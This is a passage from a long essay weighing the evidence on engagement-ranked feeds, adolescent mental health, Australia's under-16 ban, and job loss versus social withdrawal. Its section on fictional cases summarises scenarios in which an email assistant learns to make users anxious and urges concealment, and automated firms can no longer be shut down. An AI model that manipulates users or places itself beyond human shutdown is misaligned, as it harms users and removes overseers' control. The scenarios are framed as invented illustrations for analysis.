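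Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran their experiment on X without the company's help. Their browser extension used a language model to find the most hostile political posts and change how visible they were. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* gives the sample as 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Seeing fewer of these posts for ten days warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In an interview with Simon Makin, the team mentioned wellbeing and mental health only as possible targets for later work.

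Stray and colleagues did measure wellbeing, in the most informative experiment so far. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a similar extension to alter the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users. Some of the 9,386 people in the final sample saw the platforms' normal ranking, and the rest saw one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that challenge political stereotypes. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

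Together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between the parties. Their effect on wellbeing was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.037. The wellbeing measure was based on how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and whether their days had been full of things that interested them.

That margin rules out a gain as large as the one from leaving Facebook, but it would be a mistake to conclude that ranking makes no difference. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. Their phones showed them the usual feeds. Leaving Facebook removed 37 minutes a day and improved people's mood by 0.060. If the effect were proportional to time, a change that undid all the harm in eight and a half minutes would be worth

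0.060 × 8.5 / 37 ≈ 0.014,

which is well inside the margin of error. The alternatives could not have undone all of it anyway, because most of what they reordered was already the platform's own selection.

Engagement ranking could make someone worse off by showing them worse things or by keeping them on the site for longer. The experiment mainly tested the first possibility. It barely tested the second, which is the one that should worry the bus driver, because the alternative rankings cut use by only about eleven seconds a day across the three sites. On X, people stayed about a tenth longer with the new feeds. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that platforms can't all be at the point where any improvement for society would reduce engagement.

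Overall, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's commentary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the team had too little time to test the feeds on users, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". The finding is mostly consistent with the Bluesky result, because the decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The feed most like Brady's, which moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, had no significant effect on people's experience. Adding worthy material therefore seems more likely to worsen users' experience than removing abuse.

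In experiments, people feel slightly better on average after they leave Facebook, and probably after they leave Instagram. Ranking clearly changes what people see and can change how they regard their political opponents. No experiment has yet shown that it changes how happy they are, but none has been well suited to detecting such an effect. That would require changing what the ranking system optimises for on people's phones for months, letting the time they spend rise or fall as a result, and asking about their lives as well as their politics. Meta and its rivals are already able to run such an experiment.

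### What an average can hide

An average gain of 0.06 could mean that everyone gained 0.06, or that nine people in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 0.6, more than twice the average effect of a psychological intervention. The experiment's result would be the same in both cases, because nobody can observe how one person would have felt both with and without Facebook.

The second case should be detectable in principle, because the scores of those who left would be more spread out. But if the lucky tenth were scattered evenly through the sample, the spread would grow by only about 1.6%, too little for even the largest study to detect reliably. If they were mainly people who had started out unhappy, the spread might shrink instead.

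Researchers therefore look for groups that gained more than others. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for men and older women were less than half that and could be zero. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 gained more than younger users, and undecided voters and people without degrees may also have gained more than others. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, and anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find a group that stands out by chance. The result for young women is more believable than most because people had predicted it.

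Heavy users and people who are already unhappy are the obvious candidates for a badly affected minority, but the evidence conflicts. In 2018, people in a worse emotional state gained more from leaving Facebook. In 2020, in a far larger sample, neither they nor heavier users gained more. The 2026 review found larger effects on anxiety in studies whose participants used social media more, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

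It may be more useful to look at people who use an app much more than they mean to than to split a sample by total hours, because two people with the same total can differ greatly in how many of those hours they meant to spend. In the phone experiment with bonuses and limits, the time that self-control problems added varied widely from person to person. The results published in 2020 aren't broken down by how much of their use people regretted.

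### Negligible or important

Those who find the effects negligible can point out that the estimates have shrunk as the studies have grown. Seven earlier experiments averaged 0.11, and a much larger one found 0.060 and 0.041. Five weeks without Facebook helped people less than a quarter as much as an average psychological intervention. If anything, expectation inflated the estimates, since most people who sign up to quit social media presumably think that it will do them good. On this reading, the public is wrong to blame its phones for its unhappiness.

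People who consider the effects important point to the number of users. If giving up a service would make 3.8% of its billion users feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes", that is 38 million people. Giving up an app also costs almost nothing, unlike therapy. They can add that the 0.060 effect comes from people giving up one app on their own for five weeks and spending most of the time saved on other apps, and that the experiments don't measure the effects of years of heavy use.

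I think the second group is right that a small average doesn't settle the matter, but some of its arithmetic goes too far.

The 2026 review estimates that a short-term reduction in social media use worldwide could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15.4% of cases of anxiety. This estimate applies results from a few weeks, mostly with college-age volunteers, to everyone. It is also based on experiments whose average effect on depression was 0.22, while the largest study found effects of 0.039 for leaving Facebook and 0.026 for leaving Instagram, and the Instagram result could be due to chance.

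## The dispute over adolescent mental health

Most of the people in those experiments were adults, but the public argument about social media is mainly about teenagers. Hardly anyone denies that teenagers in several countries became more distressed after about 2012. The rise appears in emergency-room visits and suicide rates as well as in questionnaires. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, holds social media largely responsible, while Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, thinks the science doesn't support him. Both treated the rise as serious in a debate with each other, according to Scholars and Storytellers' *Understanding the Data*.

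There is also little argument that the heaviest users report more distress. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.

The dispute is over how much of this distress the platforms cause, and through which features. A 14-year-old on Instagram gets a feed ranked to hold her attention. She also compares herself with her classmates, gets messages from strangers and takes her phone to bed. Evidence that social media harms her may not show whether the ranking is a cause.

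Haidt and Rausch argue that the platforms are unsafe for teenagers now and, as a separate claim, that their spread contributed substantially to the rise in distress. Comparisons between countries make the second claim harder to defend. In the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report 2026, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues note that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe. Elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', though social media is just as common. If social media is a cause, its effect must depend heavily on something else that differs between countries.

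Adolescent distress was already rising while Instagram still showed posts in chronological order, which it did until 2016, and before TikTok reached Western countries, which happened later. This timing weakens the case for blaming engagement ranking in particular, but it doesn't rule ranking out, because Facebook and YouTube already ranked content by then.

### Small correlations and doubled risks

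In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 British and American adolescents. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which they considered too little to justify a change in policy. Haidt, the psychologist Jean Twenge and others reanalysed the same surveys and found much larger associations when they looked only at social media use and poor mental health among girls.

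Jeff Hancock and colleagues reviewed 226 studies and found that the correlation between social media use and mental health varied with the outcome measured. It was 0.01, or practically zero, for a broad measure of wellbeing, 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

Even a correlation of 0.13 sounds small beside a doubled risk of depression, but the two can describe the same teenagers. Take 1,000 of them, of whom 200 are heavy users:

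| | Teenagers | Depressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 96 | 12% |

Heavy users have twice the risk of depression. The correlation between heavy use and depression is 0.14, so heavy use accounts for about 2% of the variation in depression. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, ending it would prevent 24 of the 144 cases, or one in six. All these figures are correct, and researchers on each side tend to quote the ones that support their position.

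Haidt and Rausch also argue that a small average shift can greatly change the number of people who are ill. They use a wellbeing scale on which the average is 51, the standard deviation is 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people score that low. If everyone gained 0.22 standard deviations, the average effect in one review of experiments on cutting down, the share would fall to about 5%, a third fewer cases. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that depressed teenagers would gain as much as everyone else, and that results from experiments lasting a few weeks, mostly with student volunteers, apply to all teenagers.

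None of this shows whether heavy use causes depression, and hours of use don't measure what someone was doing. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026*, girls in most regions are most satisfied with their lives if they use social media for less than an hour a day, and their satisfaction falls sharply at seven hours or more. Long hours could be making girls unhappy, in which case a system that lengthens sessions would do harm, but it could also be that unhappy girls spend longer online.

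### Which comes first

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by following the same teenagers for years. If use causes depression, a girl's use should rise before her symptoms do, and if depression drives use, her symptoms should rise first.

In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) wrote that where studies find a link over time, it is that young people who already have mental-health problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show this. They point to a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. In a larger American cohort, increases in use came before increases in depression, and a separate analysis found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. Haidt and Rausch accept that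 some studies find effects in both directions.

Haidt's side now has the stronger case on the order of events, because Odgers's claim that the link runs only one way doesn't fit the data from newer cohorts. But the order of events is weak evidence of cause. A girl whose friends drop her in March may spend the spring on her phone and be depressed by September, even if the phone did not make her any worse.

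Haidt and Rausch also cite a study that Orben and Przybylski helped write, which found the link with poor mental health strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. If those years are unusually sensitive, experiments on college students will understate the harm to younger teenagers.

The cohort studies provide little evidence about ranking, because most record only hours of use. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian cohort study published in 2026, lists engagement-optimising algorithms among the reasons for concern. It also notes that earlier reviews found weak or inconsistent associations and criticised the research for its early focus on total screen time.

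### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known causal study, *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), matched the dates on which 775 colleges got access to Facebook between 2004 and 2006 with seventeen rounds of a national student health survey. Students did not choose when Facebook arrived at their college, so the study avoids the problem of whether social media use or poor mental health came first.

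Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 25% to 26% over the same period at one that does not have it yet. The first college would probably have seen the same 1-point rise without Facebook, so the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the colleges and the effects of national events that affect both equally. The method fails if depression rates at the two colleges would have changed by different amounts without Facebook, so the researchers also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time.

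They estimate that the harm, 0.085 standard deviations, is equivalent to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. It is about 22% of the harm to mental health from losing a job. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival would account for roughly 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

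The most likely explanation is that students compared themselves with others. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus, were poorer or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and Facebook's arrival changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use was responsible.

This is strong evidence that a social network can harm young adults, but *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the site had no content feed yet, so the finding is not evidence against engagement ranking. A ranked feed might make comparison worse by favouring the most enviable posts. It might also reduce comparison by replacing classmates' posts with strangers' posts about hobbies such as restoring axes. Braghieri and colleagues say that their estimates cannot directly show the effects of features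 that came later.

Other researchers have used the spread of fast internet connections in a similar way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health after broadband arrived, especially among young women and girls. They found one study that reported an improvement. It covered the United States from 2000 to 2008 and attributed the improvement mainly to stronger local economies. Broadband brought games, pornography and streaming along with social media, so it is even harder to isolate the effect of ranking in these studies.

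Odgers cites an analysis of 72 countries, co-written by Przybylski, that found no consistent link between wellbeing and the spread of social media. The analysis used broad age groups, so harm confined to 13-year-old girls would be hard to see.

### What the major reviews conclude

In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee also recognised that the platforms can harm some teenagers and help others. Haidt and Rausch object that its review relied prominently on Hancock's broad measure of wellbeing. The US Surgeon General had read the evidence differently in 2023, warning of a "profound risk" to young people.

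Part of the disagreement comes from reviewers reading different studies. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) examined three high-profile reports on adolescents and social media. The reports drew on similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped. They also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how firmly they stated their conclusions. Przybylski is a party to the dispute, but the overlap is easy to check.

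Orben led a review for the British government, *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), published in January 2026. It treats severe harm to individual children, such as sexual exploitation and deaths, as urgent whatever the average effect. According to DSIT's publication page, *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, the review stresses the lack of high-quality causal evidence on the average effect.

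In *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, a narrative review for clinicians, Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude that the evidence does not support a simple model based on screen time, and that risk depends more on the teenager's vulnerability, compulsive use, and content that is harmful or that algorithms amplify. The review does not estimate how much each factor contributes.

Odgers herself thinks the platforms need considerable reform. She calls it reasonable to require companies to consider users' ages when designing their algorithms, but expects age-based bans to be ineffective or backfire.

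### Early results from Australia's ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator considers ten services to be covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

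The ban could in principle provide evidence that no earlier experiment has, because it should take a teenager's friends off the platforms along with her, but so far most teenagers have stayed on them. The eSafety Commissioner surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the ban, and again in March and April 2026, for *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| Children aged 10 to 15 | First survey | Three months into the ban |
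|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Expected, then reported, a negative effect on themselves | 43.8% | 19.9% |
| Expected, then reported, a positive effect on themselves | 19.3% | 11.5% |

Few children needed clever tricks to keep an account. Of those who still had one, half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

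Children reported using social media about as often as before. Their sleep, self-esteem, distress, wellbeing and time with friends did not measurably change. They did more homework, but the first survey took place around the end of the Australian school year.

It would be wrong to conclude from this that social media doesn't affect wellbeing. The share of children with an account fell by only about 10 percentage points. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the average over all the children would rise by

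0.103 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02.

The survey could detect only an average change of about 0.08 standard deviations or more, given its 803 children, the regulator's strict significance test and a correlation of 0.6 between each child's two scores. Losing an account would have to help each child who lost one by nearly 0.8 standard deviations, about four times the gain assumed above, for the survey to be likely to detect the effect.

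Independent studies also find little change in use. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found more than 85% of under-16s still on restricted platforms after three months. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The ban doesn't cover the over-16s, so the rise in their use is a rough guide to what might have happened without it. The ban may therefore have reduced use among 14- and 15-year-olds a little more than their own figures suggest.

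Later in the year, another team surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one. Their daily social media use was similar to that of a different group in February 2024. CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that, as the ban reached its first anniversary, the government accused the platforms of complying slowly to discourage other countries from copying the ban.

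Researchers may yet learn something about ranking from the law, because it restricts accounts but lets people watch without one. About 10% of the children in the regulator's survey had switched from having an account to using the platforms without one. A recommender usually has less data about a viewer who isn't logged in, so these children probably see less personalised feeds. If they now watch for less time and sleep better than similar children who kept their accounts, the reduced personalisation would be a plausible reason. The regulator plans to compare children who have accounts with those who no longer do, but the comparison will need care, because children who give their real age may differ from those who don't.

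### What company documents add

Documents from lawsuits and whistleblowers bear more directly on engagement optimisation than most academic research does. Haidt and Rausch quote the line "our overall goal remains total teen time spent" from an internal Meta email. A TikTok executive wrote that children watch because the algorithm is so good, and worried that it might interfere with their sleeping, eating and looking people in the eye. Every participant in TikTok's own research said that managing their time was especially hard on TikTok compared with other social media.

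Other documents concern particular kinds of content and contact. Haidt and Rausch cite an internal study of teenage girls in six countries, in which one in three said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies and 22% said it made them feel better. In a survey that Arturo Béjar led at Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Ranking can contribute to the first problem by favouring photographs of perfect bodies, but strangers can message children even on an app with no ranking.

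Meta also ran an experiment in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which it asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Participants' expectations can influence their answers in the published experiments too, and this was a reason to design a better study rather than stop the work. The result agrees with academic findings, but it concerns a week without Facebook, and we can't conclude anything specific from it about teenagers or ranking.

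The documents show what the companies aimed for and what their staff feared. They are poor evidence of how much harm occurred, partly because lawyers chose many of the extracts to help their case. A Meta employee who calls Instagram a drug is also expressing a belief about its effects, and that belief could be wrong.

### Why a verdict is not an estimate

The juries that found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 had to decide whether claims about particular defendants were more likely true than not, while researchers estimate how much social media affects the average teenager. The answers can differ. If an app severely harmed one user in a hundred and did not affect the rest, that user could deserve to win even though a study of the average effect would find almost nothing.

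An average effect can't settle an individual case either. Among the 1,000 teenagers in the earlier example, 48 heavy users were depressed, but 24 of them would have been depressed at the ordinary rate. A juror who knew only this would put the chance that heavy use caused a given case at 50%. In general, if heavy users have R times the risk, the chance is

(R − 1) / R.

For girls in the British study R was 2.65, which gives a probability of 62%, or more likely than not. But the formula is valid only if the whole association is causal, and Haidt and Odgers disagree about whether it is. Jurors also hear about the plaintiff's life, which may influence them more than any statistic.

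Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that the verdicts went further than the research supports. He relies on the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious harm to their lives, but not for the vast majority of users. Masnick adds that broad remedies would hurt the many young people whom social media helps.

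The plaintiffs replied that their case concerned particular people, not the average user. They argued that the companies had designed a defective product, that the design had injured those people, and that the companies knew of the risk. Nesi's distinction partly supports them. She says that the narrow claim about compulsive users has driven legal action, and that stretching the word to cover ordinary use weakens the case for holding platforms responsible.

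Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the civil standard of proof, more likely than not, to the whole dispute. They say it suits cases in which neither kind of mistake is much worse than the other, but they also argue that wrongly calling social media safe would be catastrophic, while wrongly calling it unsafe would mainly make children wait. If so, a government could act even if harm were less likely than not. If the first mistake were nine times as bad as the second, a 10% chance of harm would be enough. That would be a reason for caution, but it would not make harm any more probable. The argument also depends on waiting having few drawbacks, and some of the Australian children who lost their accounts say they miss group chats about sport and homework and feel more isolated.

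## Job loss and harm to social functioning

Job displacement is the loss of paid work because machines do it more cheaply or better. If a bus company replaces its drivers with self-driving buses, the drivers lose their wages, the social standing that came with their trade, and the bargaining power that came from being able to strike.

Now suppose he keeps his job, but TikTok improves until he watches it for four hours a night. He stops visiting his brother on Sundays, gives his daughter half his attention and misses the residents' meeting about the playground. His wages are the same and the buses still run on time, but his social functioning is harmed. Social functioning is the ability to form and keep relationships, cooperate, and fill roles such as friend, parent, colleague and citizen.

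Job loss and harm to social functioning can occur separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, though people who worry about AI often mention them together.

| | Job displacement | Harm to social functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The employer, and customers who pay less | The platform, its advertisers and, in part, the user |
| Who loses | The worker and anyone who lives on his wages | The user and the people who would have had his company |
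| Where it shows | Unemployment, wages, labour's share of income | Time diaries, surveys about friendship and loneliness |
| Whether money compensates | Mostly for lost income, less for lost status | Very little |
| Whether he takes part willingly | Usually not | Usually, one evening at a time |

Economic statistics can miss the social harm entirely. An evening the driver spends with his brother involves no sale, so its loss does not appear in the national accounts. A government could tax the bus company and pay the driver his old wage, but no payment to him would bring back the evenings with him that his daughter never agreed to give up.

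People usually lose their jobs against their will but choose to use an app, and this also affects how they respond politically. When a company lays off its drivers, they share a grievance and know whom to blame. A man who has drifted away from his friends while using an app may blame only himself, and he can't easily strike against something he chooses to use. But some people are glad to leave their jobs, and a student whose whole class uses an app has little choice about joining.

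### Four combinations

| | Social functioning intact | Social functioning weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Job kept | He works and sees his friends | He works, then withdraws into his feed |
| Job lost | He lives on a pension and coaches a football team | He loses his workmates and fills his days with the feed |

If a driver kept his job but withdrew into a recommender feed or virtual reality every evening, neither full employment and rising output nor a policy that protected every job from automation would help him.

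People can live well without paid work, as retired people have for generations when they had a secure income, company and something useful to do. But a pensioner who coaches football has lost bargaining power, because he depends on whoever pays his pension and can no longer put pressure on them by refusing to work.

Job loss and harm to social functioning can each make the other worse. Suppose a driver spends 14 hours a week with other people, 8 with workmates at the depot and 6 with family and friends. Losing the job would leave him with 6 hours, or only 3 if his feed had already halved his time with family and friends. While he was working, the hours at the depot hid how little other company he had.

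### Fictional cases from industry and social life

Critch and Russell wrote several short stories about how AI could harm a whole society without anyone intending it. In "The Production Web", software that advises managers turns out to be able to do their jobs, and a later version can do engineering. Companies that insist on employing people fall behind because they can't match the prices of automated rivals. At first, goods get cheaper, quality of life rises in almost every country, and some of those who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire on.

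In this scenario, the harm begins when automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human wellbeing. This loss of leverage hurts people more than the loss of wages. Eventually the firms deplete the supply of farmland and drinking water. By then people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't safely shut them down.

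In The Cynical Email Helper, an email assistant learns to make its users nervous, a harm that doesn't depend on anyone losing a job. Julia invites a user to a party at eight, and the assistant drafts a reply asking to come at nine. It privately reminds him that he is seeing Kevin until half past eight, and adds that he needn't mention this because Julia might be jealous. As such warnings multiply over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and quick to take offence. The developers measured how much people used the product, and wish they had also asked how people felt about their email.

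In the Indulging Advice Bot scenario, users in a six-month trial almost never regret consulting a chatbot about stress, so its makers release it free. More than half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. It often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors", and when several friends receive the same advice, leaving a job or a college course together begins to feel normal. Unemployment rises even though no jobs have been automated. The trial missed this effect because it recruited individuals rather than whole groups of friends. A/B tests that assign users one at a time can miss group effects for the same reason.

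These are invented, so they can't show how likely any of this is. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, which gives workers money to spend and firms a reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens.

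They make a similar argument about culture. Harmful beliefs and practices have always existed, but they depended on people to carry them, and a practice that ruined its community tended to die out with it. Software that can create and spread ideas would weaken that limit. It could also supply patience and affection more easily than people do, as companion chatbots already try to. The economic and cultural processes could reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money to influence politics and public opinion.

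Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, and economic growth looks excellent, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food, even though entertainment in "engaging virtual worlds" may be abundant.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. The economic half of the argument also depends on politics, since voters could tax automated firms while they still have the power to do so. The cultural half seems weaker, because today's feeds compete for human viewers, who can get bored and leave, whereas the Production Web's firms need no human customers.

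### What Marienthal lost with its factory

The best-known study of how unemployment affects a community was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village of 1,486 people whose textile factory closed during the Depression. By January 1932, three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment payments. A research team spent six months there and collected records on every family and time sheets from eighty people, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020).

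In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report that average incomes had fallen to a quarter of normal wages, and that people had far more free time but did less with it. The table shows how some activities changed between the late 1920s and 1930 or 1931.

| Activity | Change | Price for the unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans | −49% | Free, after a charge ended |
| Subscriptions to a serious political newspaper | −60% | 4 groschen a copy |
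| Subscriptions to a lighter newspaper | −27% | 10 groschen a copy |
| Membership of the Social Democratic Party | −33% | Nominal fee |
| Membership of the athletic club | −52% | Nominal fee |
| Membership of the glee club | −62% | Nominal fee |

The library had recently acquired more books, so readers had not run out of things to read. The manager of the theatre club said that its actors had more time than before but had lost their enthusiasm. Weeds covered the paths of the park where families used to sit on Sundays, though almost everyone had time to tend it. The fortnightly relief payment became more important than Sunday in people's calendar.

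The factory had been the centre of social life as well as a source of wages. One man had given up cobbling to work there because a cobbler sat all day with the same two or three people. Jahoda later argued that employment, whatever it pays, provides a structure for the day, contact outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

The low prices don't rule out poverty as the cause. Some children had no shoes fit for school, and a hungry or ashamed person may avoid even a free club. The athletic and glee clubs were gradually merging with the new local branch of the Nazi party, so some of the members they lost may have moved there. Clavey (2019) places the study within Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class, which may have influenced what the researchers looked for, though library loans are harder to slant than a general impression of weariness.

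The most relevant detail for the attention economy is that the lighter of the two newspapers kept far more of its readers, even though it cost two and a half times as much. People in Marienthal seem to have favoured easy entertainment over politics and study when they were out of work, decades before any company could personalise it.

### Whether better games drew young men out of work

Entertainment might also cause people to work less. Paid hours fell by 4.5% among American men in their twenties between 2004 and 2017, compared with 1.5% among men aged 31 to 55. Over roughly the same period, the time the younger men spent on video games and other recreational computing rose by about 60%. Better games may have led them to work less, or they may have played more because they had less work.

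In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations using time diaries, in which people list what they did the previous day. They first estimated how people use additional free time by comparing states and industries that lost different amounts of work in events such as the 2008 recession. For young men, a 1% increase in leisure was associated with about a 2.5% increase in time spent gaming and computing. This made gaming and computing a "leisure luxury", an activity that grows faster than leisure as a whole.

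On those estimates, the extra leisure that young men had gained should have raised their gaming and computing by 22%. The researchers attributed the other 38% to better technology. Since these activities took up 7.8% of young men's leisure, the improvement raised the value of an hour of free time by

0.078 × 38.3% / 1.19 ≈ 2.5%,

where 1.19 measures how strongly leisure responds to the value of time. From earlier research they took a figure of 0.86 for the percentage by which people change their working hours when the reward for work changes by 1%. The estimated effect on hours worked is therefore

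2.5% × 0.86 ≈ 2.2%.

This is about 50 minutes a week, which is nearly half of the fall in young men's hours and almost three-quarters of the gap between their fall and that of older men. Using other plausible values for how strongly total leisure and the average leisure activity respond to the value of time, the researchers got reductions between 1.5% and 5.2%. When they applied the method to the 2008 recession, they attributed only about a tenth of the fall in young men's hours to games, which suggests that the method doesn't count every lost hour as an effect of games.

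The calculation depends heavily on treating unexplained gaming as the result of better games. Abraham and Kearney (2020), reviewing a 2017 draft, objected that the researchers had no places or periods in which only some men got better games, and so had to rely on many assumptions that nobody can verify. Families may simply have become more willing to support young men who were out of work. According to Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, the share of jobless young men living with a parent or close relative rose from about 46% in 2000 to 67% in 2015. Abraham and Kearney also ask why games sold to everyone should have affected only the young.

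In *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, Kimbrough (2019) used the same diaries and concluded that weaker demand for labour was the more likely cause. Young men increased their gaming time by less than they reduced their time on television, films and streaming. Men who had recently left a job did not show a significantly stronger taste for games than men who still had one. Most of the increase in gaming was among young men living with their parents, who averaged over six hours a week by 2015–17, compared with under three for other young men.

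The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, found from the 2017 draft's figures that jobless young men were spending 2.5 more hours a week on gaming and 4.7 more on study and job-hunting, while their total weekly leisure had fallen by 4.8 hours. They don't seem to have stopped working in order to play games.

The spread of television provides the variation that the games study lacked, because American regulation caused stations to open in different places at different times in the 1940s and 1950s. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, matched the openings with Social Security work records. Each new station reduced the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025) attributes most of this to people over 50, who retired about two months earlier on average.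 Workers under 50 hardly responded.

Better entertainment can therefore draw some people out of work, but the most reliable estimate of this effect is small and mainly concerns people who were close to retiring. If games have had a similar effect, young men supported by their parents are likely to be among those affected, because they too can afford to stop working.

### Where the hours would go if AI took more work

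In 2025, the evidence on AI and employment was mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

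If AI does eventually free many hours, the games study gives a rough idea of where they would go, whatever its weaknesses as an account of why people work less. Gaming and computing took up 7.8% of young men's leisure and grew about 2.5 times as fast as leisure, so they would absorb roughly

0.078 × 2.5 ≈ 19%

of each extra hour, or 12 minutes. The 2008 recession gives a similar figure. Young men lost nearly four hours of paid work a week, and their gaming and computing rose by one. Other groups would put less of the time into games, though they might watch more television or scroll through a feed instead. The diaries end in 2017, and a man who loses his job today has a more accurate feed on his phone.

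Some of the time freed by job loss would go to other people. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), adults with a child under six spent 3.3 hours a day caring for children if they had no job, compared with 1.7 hours if they had one. This difference overstates the effect of being laid off, because many of the parents without jobs left work to look after their children.

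People who lose their jobs also lose company they didn't have to arrange. Americans in their thirties, forties and fifties spend much of their time with colleagues, according to Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* To replace that company, an unemployed person has to call someone, agree on a time and risk a refusal, while an app is available at once. They could therefore spend the freed hours on a feed even if they would rather be with friends.

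Erik Hurst, one of the researchers on the games study, worries about what will happen when young men who have worked little reach their thirties and forties without the experience employers want. Someone who spends a year out of work playing games may find it harder to return to work, so a temporary job loss can become a lasting one.

### Time with friends and time alone

Americans were already spending less time together before AI replaced much human work. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that average time socialising fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day in twenty years. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for everyone aged 15 and over, and its third row is the first divided by the second.

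| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day spent socialising | 41 | 35 |
| Share of people who socialised on a given day | 38% | 30% |
| Minutes among those who socialised | 108 | 117 |
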